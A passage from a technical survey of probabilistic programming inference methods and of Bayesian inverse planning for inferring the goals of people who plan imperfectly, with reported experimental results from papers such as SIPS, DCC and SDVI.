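Drawing k from its prior keeps the arithmetic simple, but it can be slow. In the earlier example, only two of the ten values of k explained the walk, each with a likelihood of 0.5, so a jump to the short-sighted path succeeds one time in five. The sampler accepts the return jump only 9% of the time. The long-run share is still 0.68, but the chain changes path less often, so it takes longer to reach that share. With 100 possible values of k, one jump in 50 would succeed.

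Van Assen and Hinne describe how Hastie and Green compared two models of the number of goals in 1,040 English football matches. One model had an extra parameter for how much the scores varied. Hastie and Green had to know roughly where this parameter's value lay before they could sample efficiently, because the sampler accepted almost no jumps when the proposed values were centred on 1.0, but the jumps worked well when the values were centred on 0.015.

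The best β can also differ between paths, as it did in the maze experiments, so a sampler that keeps its current β when it jumps to another path will often have a poor value for the new path and reject the jump. Zhou and colleagues call this a loss of locality.

### Automating the bookkeeping

Working out these ratios by hand is tedious, and mistakes are easy to make. Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka (2020), in *Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming*, had the software do it. An involution is an operation that undoes itself when repeated, such as swapping the contents of two boxes. Involutive MCMC writes every move as an involution on a pair, the current trace plus a record of spare choices. The user supplies the model, a program that draws the spare choices, and a program for the swap. For the walker, the last two could be:

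```
spare(trace):
    if trace.type is noisy:
        k = sample(1 to 10, equally likely)

swap(trace, spare):
    if trace.type is noisy:
        set type to short-sighted
        move k from spare to trace
    else:
        set type to noisy
        move k from trace to spare
```

The system, Gen, runs the swap, computes the probability of each pair, obtains the Jacobian by automatic differentiation, and accepts or rejects the result. It also detects errors in the specification, such as a swap that doesn't undo itself. Gen stores a trace as a dictionary of named values, so traces can have different sets of names, and two paths can share a variable such as β.

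One of the paper's examples works on formulas generated by a grammar. The spare program picks a random position in the formula and draws a new sub-formula for it. The swap inserts the new sub-formula and keeps the old one in the spare record, so the move can be reversed. The same move could replace "after posting the letter" in a generated goal with a condition of a different length. Gen calculates the right ratio for any valid move, but the programmer still has to design a move that the sampler will accept reasonably often.

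An observer may want an answer after each action. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) provides one by tracking many weighted traces, called particles, at once. When a new action arrives, the algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that action. It then resamples, which makes several copies of heavy particles and tends to remove light ones. As van de Meent and colleagues explain, this replaces guessing and checking whole traces with a series of smaller problems.

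The walker's steps arrive in sequence, which suits SMC, but the program draws the walker's type only once, at the start. If the early steps look noisy, resampling may remove every short-sighted particle, and copying the survivors will never bring one back. The algorithm therefore also needs a way to revise particles.

Lew, Matheos and colleagues (2023), in *SMCP3*, let the programmer write such revisions as a pair of probabilistic programs. The forward program proposes a new trace from the old one, and the backward program proposes an old trace from the new one. Gen then works out how the particle's weight should change:

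change in weight = [γ(new) × backward(old | new)] / [γ(old) × forward(new | old)]

Suppose the forward program turns a noisy particle into a short-sighted one by drawing k from its prior, and the backward program removes k again. With the likelihoods above, the particle's weight is then multiplied by 2.1. This is the same ratio that Metropolis–Hastings used to decide whether to accept a jump. SMCP3 also allows proposals that are elaborate computations whose probabilities have no convenient formula, which earlier methods of this kind did not. In applications to 3D object tracking, time series and clustering, Lew and colleagues found that SMCP3 could both improve the estimates and reduce the computation they required.

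*SMCP3* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of the paper, explains why this matters for value learning. An AI system that is unsure what someone wants should act cautiously or ask, so it needs a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty. If its particle filter had lost all the short-sighted particles, the system would be overconfident and fail to ask.

### Divide, Conquer and Combine

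Many probabilistic languages offer a general-purpose sampler that requires no custom jumps. It picks one random choice in the trace, changes it, and reruns the rest of the program. If the change makes the program take a different path, the sampler redraws the later choices, usually from the prior, and the new values seldom fit the data.

Zhou and colleagues tested the general-purpose sampler and four other standard methods on 150 data points from five clusters on a line. The program didn't fix the number of clusters, and its prior put about a 3% probability on five. The correct posterior probability of five clusters was 99.98%, but none of the methods recovered it with a million samples each.

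Their alternative, Divide, Conquer, and Combine (DCC), runs an ordinary sampler within each path, estimates each path's total Z_k, and weights the separate conclusions by those estimates. It therefore doesn't rely on jumps between paths to weigh them against each other. Z_k can't be read off from a sampler confined to one path, so DCC estimates it separately by drawing traces from a distribution q centred on the places the sampler visited and averaging γ(x) / q(x) over them.

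DCC finds the paths during inference. It first runs the program forwards repeatedly and records which paths come up. Later it occasionally lets a sampler propose a move to any path. If the move leads to a new path, DCC adds the path to its list even if the proposed trace fits poorly, then runs a few sampling steps there to look for better ones. An ordinary sampler would reject the poor trace and keep no record of the path. DCC spends most of its time on paths that seem to have a large Z_k and the rest on those it has hardly explored.

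On the clustering problem, DCC gave accurate estimates with the same budget of a million samples. It usually found the five-cluster path after about 10,000 samples and visited only 23 to 27 of the infinitely many paths. Zhou and colleagues then changed the prior to favour about 90 clusters and make five extremely improbable. Given the data, five clusters still had a posterior probability of 0.9976. DCC started near 90 and moved down to five. The general-purpose sampler stayed near its starting point and estimated the probability of five clusters as exactly zero in every run.

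In a third experiment, the program generated formulas, which is closer to the problem of inferring a goal that nobody listed in advance. The researchers took 30 data points from the function −x + 2 sin(5x²) and allowed 26 structures. DCC predicted new data better than the general-purpose sampler, with an average log score of −28.6 against −32.7, and its results varied much less between runs (standard deviation 0.4 against 8.5). Four structures received most of the probability. Two had the same form as the function that generated the data, and two replaced its straight line with a sine wave, which looks almost the same over a short range. DCC kept all four, while the general-purpose sampler tended to get stuck on one.

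### A variational version

Reichelt and colleagues replaced the sampling with optimisation in *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*. Variational inference takes a convenient family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts their parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. It does this by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which never exceeds the logarithm of the evidence (here log Z_k). Earlier methods fitted one approximation to each variable and used it on every path where the variable appeared. Support Decomposition Variational Inference (SDVI) fits a separate approximation to each path, so β can have one approximate distribution for a noisy walker and another for a short-sighted one.

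If L_k is the ELBO for path k, the best weight for the path is

exp(L_k) / Σ_l exp(L_l)

When every approximation is perfect, exp(L_k) equals Z_k and the weights are exact. Otherwise, a path loses weight if its posterior is hard to approximate. Suppose the noisy walker's approximation is perfect but the short-sighted walker's ELBO is 1 below log Z. The estimated Z for the short-sighted path drops from 0.030 to 0.011, and its weight from 0.68 to 0.44. With the conclusions from the earlier table, the probability that the walker prefers the café falls from 0.65 to 0.45, so the approximation error alone changes the inferred goal.

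SDVI allocates computation by successive halving. It trains all the approximations for a while, stops training the half with the lowest ELBOs, and repeats this until a chosen number remain. The researchers tested it on a harder clustering problem, with 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions from five clusters. SDVI's most probable number of clusters was five in three runs and six in the other two. DCC's answers ranged from 11 to 16, while a standard variational method always gave 25, the most it could represent. DCC did poorly partly because the researchers used a simple sampler within each path, which changed one variable at a time and so moved slowly in 100 dimensions.

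A problem within one path can affect the comparison between paths. In the two runs that produced an answer of six, the approximation for five clusters had settled on a poor solution that missed some of the clusters. Its ELBO was therefore too low, and the six-cluster path scored highest.

### What can go wrong on a finite budget?

Both methods depend on finding the right paths. SDVI normally finds them by running the program forwards, without using the data. If short-sightedness had a prior probability of one in a thousand, 1,000 runs would have a 37% chance of missing it. A path the algorithm never finds receives no weight, however well it would have explained the person's behaviour. In the earlier table, missing the short-sighted path would reverse the conclusion about the café, and nothing in the output would show that an explanation was missing. DCC uses the data to guide its search,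 which reduces this risk but can't remove it.

There may also be too many paths to treat separately. If a walker could be distracted at each of 20 steps, and each distraction added a variable for its strength, the program would have more than a million paths. A recursive program can have infinitely many. Reichelt and colleagues expect SDVI to perform poorly when many paths have substantial weight, and suggest that reversible jumps may then work better because they don't have to characterise each path in full.

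These failures are compatible with the mathematical guarantees. Zhou and colleagues proved that DCC's answer converges to the correct posterior as the number of iterations grows without limit, provided that it eventually finds every path with nonzero probability, keeps returning to each one, and uses estimates that are correct in the limit. Boreale and Collodi (2026), in *Parallelizable Feynman–Kac Models for Universal Probabilistic Programming*, proved a similar result for particle filters on programs with unbounded loops, as the number of particles tends to infinity. But theorems of this kind don't establish how long convergence takes, so a sampler that is correct in the limit can still give a useless answer after a million samples.

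An observer can check whether the budget was large enough by running the algorithm several times from different starting points. If the path weights differ between runs, the budget was too small. Matching weights are weaker evidence that it was large enough, since the general-purpose sampler's runs in the 90-cluster experiment all gave zero.

### Inference on graphics processors

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has gone into reducing the computing time per sample. A graphics processor can score many thousands of particles at once, but only if it performs the same operations on all of them. Programs with varying structure are hard to run this way, because one particle may be running line 5 while another is running line 8.

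GenJAX, a version of Gen for graphics processors, avoids the conflict by running both branches for every particle and keeping the result from the branch the particle took (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*). A variable that doesn't exist on that branch, such as a noisy walker's k, gets a placeholder meaning "not a number". This wastes work, since the processor would run both planners for every walker. Loops also need a maximum length fixed before the program is compiled, so a program can't allow an unlimited number of errands. Within these limits GenJAX is very fast, and it matched the speed of hand-optimised code on a simple coin-flipping model.

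Speed doesn't make up for a poor algorithm, though. Becker and colleagues fitted a curve to data with outliers. Guessing and checking still gave poor curves with 100,000 particles, close to the limit of the processor's memory. A custom MCMC algorithm found good curves on the same hardware.

Other systems keep more of the flexibility. Rojas Collins's 2025 thesis, *Probabilistic Programming over Heterogeneous Language and Hardware Targets*, divides the work between an ordinary processor, which can handle a growing number of clusters, and a graphics processor, which does the repetitive calculations. This cut the time for one inference from more than an hour to seconds. Boreale and Collodi's particle filter advances all its particles by one step of the program at a time, so it can process them together even when the program contains unbounded loops.

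Van Assen and Hinne's method automates the jumps between models. Every particle stores values for all the candidate models, including those it isn't currently using. The sampler builds its proposals from these stored values, so a noisy walker that becomes short-sighted would get a k close to values that already explain the data fairly well. On the football data, the sampler accepted 92% of its jumps between models, compared with 58% for the hand-tuned original, and produced more than three times as many effectively independent samples per second. When the researchers ran the hand-tuned jump on the graphics processor too, its rate was about three times that of the automatic one.

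They also compared two models of exchange rates, with 17 and 21 parameters. Their method took 13 minutes, while the method from *Transport Reversible Jump Proposals* (2022), which trains neural networks to suggest jumps, took more than eight hours. The two methods accepted a similar share of jumps (7% and 8%) and the older program ran on an ordinary processor, so much of the gap comes from hardware. The new method needs a complete list of candidate models at the start, so it would suit an observer with a dozen theories of human error better than one whose program can generate an unlimited number of goals.

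The likelihood is quick to compute in the experiments described here, which involve clusters, curves, football scores and exchange rates. In inverse planning, however, each new hypothesis may require solving a planning problem. If one plan takes a hundredth of a second, a million samples take nearly three hours on a single processor. Reusing earlier results can reduce this time. *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs* (2026) describes how to update a trace's probability after a change without recalculating all of it, and the saving grows with the size of the dataset. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a particle method for inferring goals, saves planning time by extending each particle's plan only as new actions require.

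## How well does inverse planning recover goals from people who plan imperfectly?

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that a person plans all the way to the goal and knows the value of every action, so their only mistakes come from sometimes choosing a worse action by chance. Real people also make mistakes while planning, because they stop before they have seen where a route leads. An observer can model this by putting a limited planner inside the probabilistic program and inferring which goal would lead such a planner to the observed behaviour.

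### A robot's path planner as the human model

*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, 2017) uses a randomised path planner from robotics. The planner grows a tree of reachable points from the agent's start. In each round it picks a random spot on the map, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and moves a random fraction of the way towards the spot. If no obstacle is in the way, the new point joins the tree. Once the tree is large enough and has a clear line to the goal, the planner traces the route back to the start and shortens it with many small random adjustments. It can also repeat the process several times and keep the shortest route. One attempt without adjustments gives erratic paths, while ten attempts with 1,000 adjustments each give nearly the best path, so the numbers of attempts and adjustments represent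 how carefully the agent plans.

This planner is easy to run, but the probability that it produces a particular path is hard to calculate. Each run involves thousands of random choices, and many different sets of choices can lead to the same path. Researchers call the likelihood intractable because the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all these sets.

One of the paper's two remedies, cascading resimulation, arranges for the unknown probability to cancel. It is a form of Metropolis–Hastings. Whenever the sampler proposes a new goal g′, it also runs the planner to get a new path to that goal. The planner's probability of producing the new path then appears in both halves of the acceptance ratio, once because the model contains the planner and once because the proposal used it. The same happens with the old path, which leaves

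r = [P(g′) / P(g)] × [q(g | g′) / q(g′ | g)] × [P(data | path′) / P(data | path)]

The last factor is how well the new path fits the recorded positions relative to the old one, which is easy to calculate if the amount of noise in the recordings is known. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand and the sampler is equally likely to propose either, it accepts a new path that fits half as well as the old one with probability 1/2.

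Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone flying near an enclosure. On one map, the enclosure had openings at the top and bottom, and the inferred goals lay outside it because a drone heading inside could have taken a much shorter path through the bottom. When the researchers closed the bottom opening and kept the same recorded flight, a substantial share of the inferred goals moved inside. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in people's judgements about walls with and without gaps. But the sampler ran the planner nearly half a million times to interpret one partial flight, using 480 separate chains of 1,000 moves each.

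Most of those runs are wasted if a freshly planned path rarely fits the data. The other remedy, nested inference, estimates the planner's probability instead of cancelling it. Write u for the planner's internal choices and z for its output. A second algorithm looks at the goal and the output, guesses K sets of internal choices from a proposal q, and averages the results:

estimate of P(z | g) = average of P(u, z | g) / q(u | g, z)

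Suppose a walker first picks one of 100 waypoints at random, and only one is compatible with where the walker was seen. Given that waypoint, the observed positions have a probability of 0.5, so their true likelihood is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If the second algorithm guesses waypoints at random, 99 estimates out of 100 are zero and the other is 0.5. If it picks the right waypoint 80% of the time, most estimates are 0.00625 and the rest are zero. Both sets of estimates average 0.005, but only the second is useful after a few tries. To make such guesses, the researchers trained a neural network on 10,000 runs of a planner with an optional waypoint. With it, the algorithm gave accurate results at about 115 milliseconds per sample, while cascading resimulation did poorly with a similar amount of computing time. Because the estimates are right on average, a poor network slows the sampler but doesn't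 stop it from converging to the correct posterior.

The paper's one example with real people used video of two colleagues walking around tables. The estimated probability that they were heading for the same place was 0.63 after a short stretch and 0.82 after a longer one. The judgements of 30 onlookers moved in the same direction.

These methods assume that every run of the program makes the same set of random choices. The planner can still make any number of choices internally, because the surrounding program treats the whole path as one choice. The methods don't cover programs that branch outside the planner, such as the walker program, which draws k only for short-sighted walkers. That extension was left for future work.

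*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) used the same kind of planner for agents that reason about each other. On a map of Bremen, a chaser imagines where a runner might go, and the imagined runner also imagines the chaser. Each of the chaser's K possible routes requires L imagined routes for the runner, so the number of planner runs multiplies with each level of reasoning.

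### A person who plans a little, acts, and plans again

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), in which the number of random choices varies. One of the paper's test worlds, Doors, Keys & Gems, is a maze in which an agent wants one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once, so an agent that uses a key on the wrong door may never be able to reach its gem.

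The model of the agent, in simplified form, is:

```
goal = sample(from the goal prior)
plan = empty
for each time step:
    if plan has no action for this step and state:
        budget = sample(negative binomial(r, q))
        plan = plan + noisy_search(state, goal, budget)
    take the planned action
    observe(recorded state, allowing for noise)
```

The budget is the number of states the agent explores before it stops planning. After each state, the agent continues with probability q, and it stops at the r-th failure to continue. The researchers mostly used r = 2 and q = 0.95, which gives an average of 38 states and makes very short and very long searches unlikely.

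The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. A* gives each state it could explore next a score f, which is the length of the path to it plus a heuristic estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest score, while the noisy version picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). A state that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be picked at γ = 0.1, but only 7.4 times less likely at γ = 0.5.

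When the budget runs out, the search returns a partial plan that leads to the last state it picked. This is how the agent wastes a key. Suppose the blue gem is behind two locked doors, the agent has one key, and the heuristic ignores doors. The square just past the first door looks close to the gem, so a short search may well end there. The agent follows its plan, uses the key, and gets stuck at the second door. With a longer search, the agent could have found the problem and collected more keys first.

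The agent draws a new search budget and plans again only when its plan runs out or something unexpected happens. A ten-step walk might come from one long search, with one budget in the trace, or from three short searches, with three budgets. Each search also makes a random choice for every state it explores. Two explanations of the same walk can therefore contain different variables even if the goal is the same in both.

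### How does the observer keep up?

SIPS gives each particle a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, it extends only the plans that have run out, then compares the agent's position under each particle's plan with its observed position. The comparison allows for only a little observation noise (a standard deviation of a quarter of a square), so a particle that is one square off has its weight reduced by a factor of about 3,000.

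The weights can quickly become concentrated on a few particles. SIPS measures this with the effective sample size, which equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight. SIPS resamples the particles when the effective sample size drops below a chosen threshold, which was a quarter of the number of particles in the main experiments.

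Resampling can eliminate the right goal, so SIPS also has two Metropolis–Hastings "rejuvenation" moves that revise particles. One proposes a new goal, favouring goals close to the agent's current state, and plans a new route to it. The other picks a time near the point where the planned route departs from the agent's actual route and plans again from there. Either move may change the number of budgets in the trace. Gen calculates the acceptance ratio automatically.

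Standard Bayesian IRL has to work out good actions for every goal before observing anything. SIPS defers most of this work and skips it for states the agent doesn't approach.

### How accurate and how fast is it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS in four worlds, including Taxi, where a taxi delivers a passenger on a small grid; Block Words, where an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words; and Intrusion Detection, where an attacker has 20 possible targets and methods on a computer network. The number of possible states ranges from 125 in Taxi to about 10³⁰ in Intrusion Detection.

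They compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL, both of which assume a Boltzmann-rational agent. The standard version estimated the value of each action by updating up to 250,000 randomly chosen states. The oracle version updated only the states that agents in the test data visited, which had to be supplied in advance. It therefore couldn't be used to infer a person's goals live, but it separates the effect of the human model from the effect of limited computing time. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the behaviour, and the average seconds per step.

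| World | Goals | SIPS | Standard IRL | Oracle IRL | SIPS time | Standard time | Oracle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 154 | 7.01 |
| Block Words | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 2.12 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 6.00 |

SIPS easily beats standard IRL in the three larger worlds. In Doors, Keys & Gems and in Intrusion Detection, standard IRL does no better than guessing, mostly for computational reasons. In Taxi, which is small enough for the value estimates to settle, standard IRL is more accurate than SIPS, and the oracle version is more accurate than SIPS in every world by this point. So the table is good evidence that modelling a limited planner saves computation, but much weaker evidence that it identifies goals better. The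 timings are also rough, because the two methods ran on different computers and in different programming languages.

SIPS does better relative to the oracle when less behaviour has been observed. After a quarter of the behaviour, it was ahead in three worlds, most clearly in Doors, Keys & Gems (0.74 against 0.44). It also tends to assign the true goal a higher probability. In Block Words, that probability averaged 0.90 after three quarters of the behaviour, compared with 0.45 for the oracle. A choice of plan affects many steps, so a few steps can be strong evidence for a plan and hence for a goal.

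That confidence isn't always justified. On the non-optimal attacks in Intrusion Detection, SIPS ranked the true goal first 80% of the time and gave it an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that large is possible only if nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so SIPS had practically ruled out the true goal in about a fifth of the cases. The researchers had turned off rejuvenation in these runs because it is hard to tune and slows the algorithm. Without it, a goal that lost all its particles could not come back.

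An older method, plan recognition as planning, was usually the most accurate. For each goal, it finds the shortest route from the agent's current state, and lowers the goal's probability if that route plus the steps already taken is much longer than the best route from the start. Given the first three quarters of the non-optimal behaviour, it ranked the true goal first in 83% of cases in Doors, Keys & Gems and in every case in the other worlds. But it has to plan again for every goal at every step, which took up to 30 times as long as SIPS. It also assumes that the agent can still reach its goal, so it cannot explain the behaviour of an agent that has already made its goal unreachable.

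### Failed plans

The researchers designed some walks to show this kind of failure. In one, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem. SIPS with rejuvenation infers that the agent wants the blue gem, and still does so after the agent gets stuck. Plan recognition rules out the red gem before the failure, but afterward it returns to giving all three gems equal probability.

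The oracle version of IRL settles on the red gem, partly because of discounting. If a gem is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9, stepping towards the gem rather than away from it gains 0.17 when the gem is two steps away, but only 0.07 when it is ten steps away. Under the model, agents therefore head more reliably for nearby gems, so a step in an ambiguous direction counts as evidence for the nearest one. Once the key is gone and the agent can't reach any gem, every action has the same value, so further behaviour provides no evidence about the goal.

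In a pilot study, people watched ten walks, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and rated how likely each gem was to be the goal. SIPS's probabilities correlated with their average ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for oracle IRL, even though the researchers had raised β to 5 to bring oracle IRL's answers closer to people's. The difference is large, but the sample was tiny. The main text reports eight participants and the supplement reports five.

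### What if the person plans differently?

The non-optimal behaviour in the accuracy tests came from the same planning model that SIPS used to interpret it, which makes inferring goals easier than it would be with real people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested SIPS, with its assumptions unchanged, on behaviour from other sources in two of the worlds. The figures are again the share of cases in which SIPS ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the behaviour.

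| Source of the behaviour | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| The planner SIPS assumes (average budget 38) | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Average budget 8 (q = 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Average budget 18 (q = 0.9) | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Average budget 19 (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average budget 76 (r = 4) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Noisier search (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Less noisy search (γ = 0.02) | 0.77 | 0.87 |
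| A different search heuristic | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| A Boltzmann-rational agent | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| An optimal agent | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five people | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Moderate errors about the budget or the noise do little harm to goal inference in Block Words and somewhat more in the maze. Some of these conditions are repeated in the supplement with results that differ by 0.1, so small differences in the table mean little.

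The heuristic matters more. In the maze, the mismatched agents used a better heuristic than SIPS assumed, which accounted for walls, and their goals were easier to infer. In Block Words, the mismatched agents only counted unmet goal conditions, which is a poor guide to what to do next, and accuracy fell to 0.43. Accuracy was no better (0.37) when SIPS assumed the same heuristic, so the main problem was that the agents behaved almost at random.

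A cleaner test in the supplement reverses the roles. When agents used the good heuristic, accuracy was 0.77 if SIPS also assumed that heuristic, but 0.33 if it assumed the poor one, not far above the 0.20 expected from guessing among five words. The agents' behaviour was readable here, and accuracy fell because the observer had the wrong model of how they thought ahead. The researchers leave open whether observers in general need a good model of other people's heuristics.

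The last row is the most relevant to value learning because it shows results for real people with known goals instead of walks that researchers drew. Five people from MIT each solved 15 puzzles in each world, with goals that the experimenters had given them. Without being adjusted to the individuals, SIPS identified the goal in 79% of cases in the maze, where guessing would have been right a third of the time, and in 73% of cases in Block Words. The paper doesn't report how the IRL observers did on the same plans, so the result shows that SIPS can infer goals from real behaviour in these puzzles, but not that it succeeds because of its account of human planning.

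### Slips, short-sighted plans and confused goals

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two kinds of mistake to the SIPS model, which already accounts for limited planning. At each step the agent may take an unplanned action by accident, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It may also confuse its goal with a similar one for a while, for example by spelling "paer" when it means to spell "pear", and later correct itself. The program keeps the original goal separate from the one the agent is currently pursuing, and the observer tries to infer the original.

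Which of these explanations is most likely depends on what the person does. If someone takes one step out of the house and goes back for their keys, they probably slipped up in the moment. If they get all the way to the bus stop first, a failure to plan is more likely. The researchers designed 16 animations for each of two worlds, Doors, Keys & Gems and Block Words. Some showed an agent that made no mistakes, and the rest made one kind of mistake more plausible than the others. The researchers compared people's judgements with those of the full model, versions that left out one kind of mistake, and a Boltzmann-rational model.

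In the maze, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people. The model left out confused goals there, because a goal such as "the red gem" is hard to garble. When an agent used up its key on the way to a red gem that it could no longer reach, both people and the full model immediately inferred that it wanted the red gem. The Boltzmann-rational model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. In Block Words, the full model's correlation with 27 people's judgements was 0.86. After seeing "paer", people inferred "pear", while the Boltzmann-rational model gave "reap" a higher probability because the agent could spell it in fewer moves.

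The full model correlated best with people's judgements overall in both worlds. But when agents in the maze made only accidental moves, models with only action noise fitted those judgements slightly better. So did some simpler models in Block Words when the agent planned badly or slipped. The agent needed only one or two actions to undo its planning mistakes in Block Words, and Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were too brief to look much different from accidents.

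The researchers fitted each model's parameters to the same judgements they were trying to explain, which tends to favour models with more parameters. They checked for this by comparing the models across all the parameter settings they had tried, and the full model still performed best in nearly all of them.

People also seem to infer goals without working out exactly what went wrong. Participants noticed a mistake in 81% of the relevant cases in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. An observer that needs to infer only the goal may similarly be able to leave the type of mistake uncertain. If it needs to know the type, it could watch the person in a different situation. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* treats this as experimental design, in which the observer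 picks the environment that should reveal most about how the person thinks. A maze where poor planning leads to a long detour would distinguish poor planning from an accidental action better than one where the person can turn back after a step.

### A faster version with fewer hidden choices

The random budgets and random searches in the 2020 model mean that inverting it takes a lot of computation, since each particle represents just one way the agent might have thought. A later version makes the search deterministic. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses this version as the basis for a system that generates candidate goals. At each step, the agent searches up to a fixed budget B and updates its estimate of how much effort it would take to reach the goal starting with each possible action. It then acts with Boltzmann noise on those estimates, so it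 is more likely to take actions that seem to require less effort. Unlike in the usual Boltzmann-rational model, the estimates come from a limited search and can be wrong, so the agent can still walk into a dead end. Because the search is deterministic, the observer can calculate the probability of each action directly, without guessing at a hidden search.

With G possible goals, T time steps and a budget of B rounds of search per goal at each step, the total computation grows in proportion to G × B × T. Three gems, a budget of 100 and a walk of 30 steps need at most 9,000 rounds of search. Doubling the length of the walk only doubles this limit, which doesn't depend on the size of the maze. Xuan's *Research Statement* reports a speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, compared with roughly one action per second at best in the 2020 experiments.

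The faster version also has less varying structure. The agent no longer draws a budget whenever it replans, so every trace for a given walk has the same entries. The observer may not need to sample either. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning (2026)*, SIPS places one particle on each combination of goal and belief, covering them all exactly. Varying structure made it easy to model a person who plans intermittently, but it doesn't seem essential for inferring goals in worlds like these.

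People may not imagine each other's searches in much detail either. In the 2024 study, the model fitted people's guesses slightly better when it assumed breadth-first search, which explores outwards in every direction, than when it assumed A*. A larger planning budget also improved the fit.

### What did the observer know in advance?

SIPS is given an exact map, the effect of every action, a list of goals that includes the right one, and a heuristic that the researchers chose to suit each world. The researchers acknowledge that people can have an unlimited number of goals, that many goals are only steps towards others, and that actions outside a puzzle often have uncertain effects. Later versions address some of these problems by proposing goals as they go or by using what people say.

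With that information, the experiments are good evidence that an observer can infer a person's goal from a failed attempt. This is narrower than learning what people value. The participants who solved the puzzles had been given their goals, so the experimenters could check the inferences, but nobody can check in the same way whether a smoker really wants to quit. Limited planning also doesn't explain the smoker's behaviour very well, since someone who regrets every cigarette can usually foresee the consequences of the next one.

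Researchers have since modelled other human limits in a similar way. *More Than Irrational (2025)* infers an agent's rate of forgetting from its actions as they occur. It uses nested particle filters because the observer has to track both this rate and what the agent currently remembers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning (2025)* uses traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads and infers which parts of a scene a driver tends to overlook. The method recovered these biases reliably, but the drivers were simulated and it was given their reward function.

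## What can be done when the possible goals cannot be listed?

SIPS started every puzzle with a list of goals that included the right one. *GRAIL* (2026) notes that a known, closed set of candidate goals is still the standard assumption in much of the research on recognising goals. This assumption rarely holds outside puzzles. Someone who takes oats and fruit out of a cupboard might be making any of a huge number of dishes, most of which no programmer would think to list.

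Bayes' rule still applies, but the observer needs a prior that covers unlisted goals and a way to find the few worth scoring. A short grammar can supply the prior, but finding those goals is much harder.

### A grammar for the walker's goals

A goal grammar is a set of rules for building long goals out of short ones. Here is one for the walker, with a probability for each rule:

```
goal  → visit(place)             0.7
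      | then(goal, goal)         0.2
      | avoiding(place, goal)    0.1
place → café | doughnut shop | post office | library
                                 0.25 each
```

To draw a goal from the prior, a program starts with the symbol "goal", picks a rule at random, and keeps replacing symbols until none are left. The prior probability of the result is the product of the probabilities of all the choices. For visit(café), that is 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.175. A longer goal is to go to the post office and then to the café without passing the doughnut shop:

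then(visit(post office), avoiding(doughnut shop, visit(café)))

Its prior is 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.25) × (0.1 × 0.25) × (0.7 × 0.25), or about 0.00015, which is one in 6,500.

Like the earlier arithmetic formulas, these goals have no maximum length, but each "goal" symbol leads to only 0.5 new ones on average, so the process always ends and the probabilities sum to 1. This isn't true of every grammar. If the only rules were "visit" (probability 0.4) and "then" (probability 0.6), a third of the runs would never finish.

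The grammar also penalises complexity. Adding "avoiding the doughnut shop" to a goal divides its prior by 40, so the observer will favour the longer goal only if it makes the walker's actions more than 40 times as probable.

The observer still has to choose which goals to score. The grammar produces 548 different goals that use up to four of the "goal" rules, and 862,116 that use up to eight. At a hundredth of a second per plan, planning for every goal would take about five seconds in the first case and 2.4 hours in the second. Drawing goals at random from the prior isn't much better, since 1,000 draws have an 86% chance of missing the longer goal above. A partly correct goal may also explain the actions no better than a completely wrong one, so the observer can't always reach the answer by small improvements. Byers, Zhao and Niv, in *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, describe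 search over such spaces as notoriously intractable.

A simulation by Byers and colleagues also shows how much depends on the choice of grammar. They modelled an agent that picks its own goals in a game with three shapes and 5,832 possible arrangements. Their handwritten grammar favoured symmetrical arrangements, which have short descriptions. Some of these were also the easiest to reach, but only because of how shapes changed in this game, and they expect the grammar would do badly if the shapes changed in other ways. A goal with a short description in the programmer's grammar is not necessarily one that people often have.

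### What do people's own goals look like as programs?

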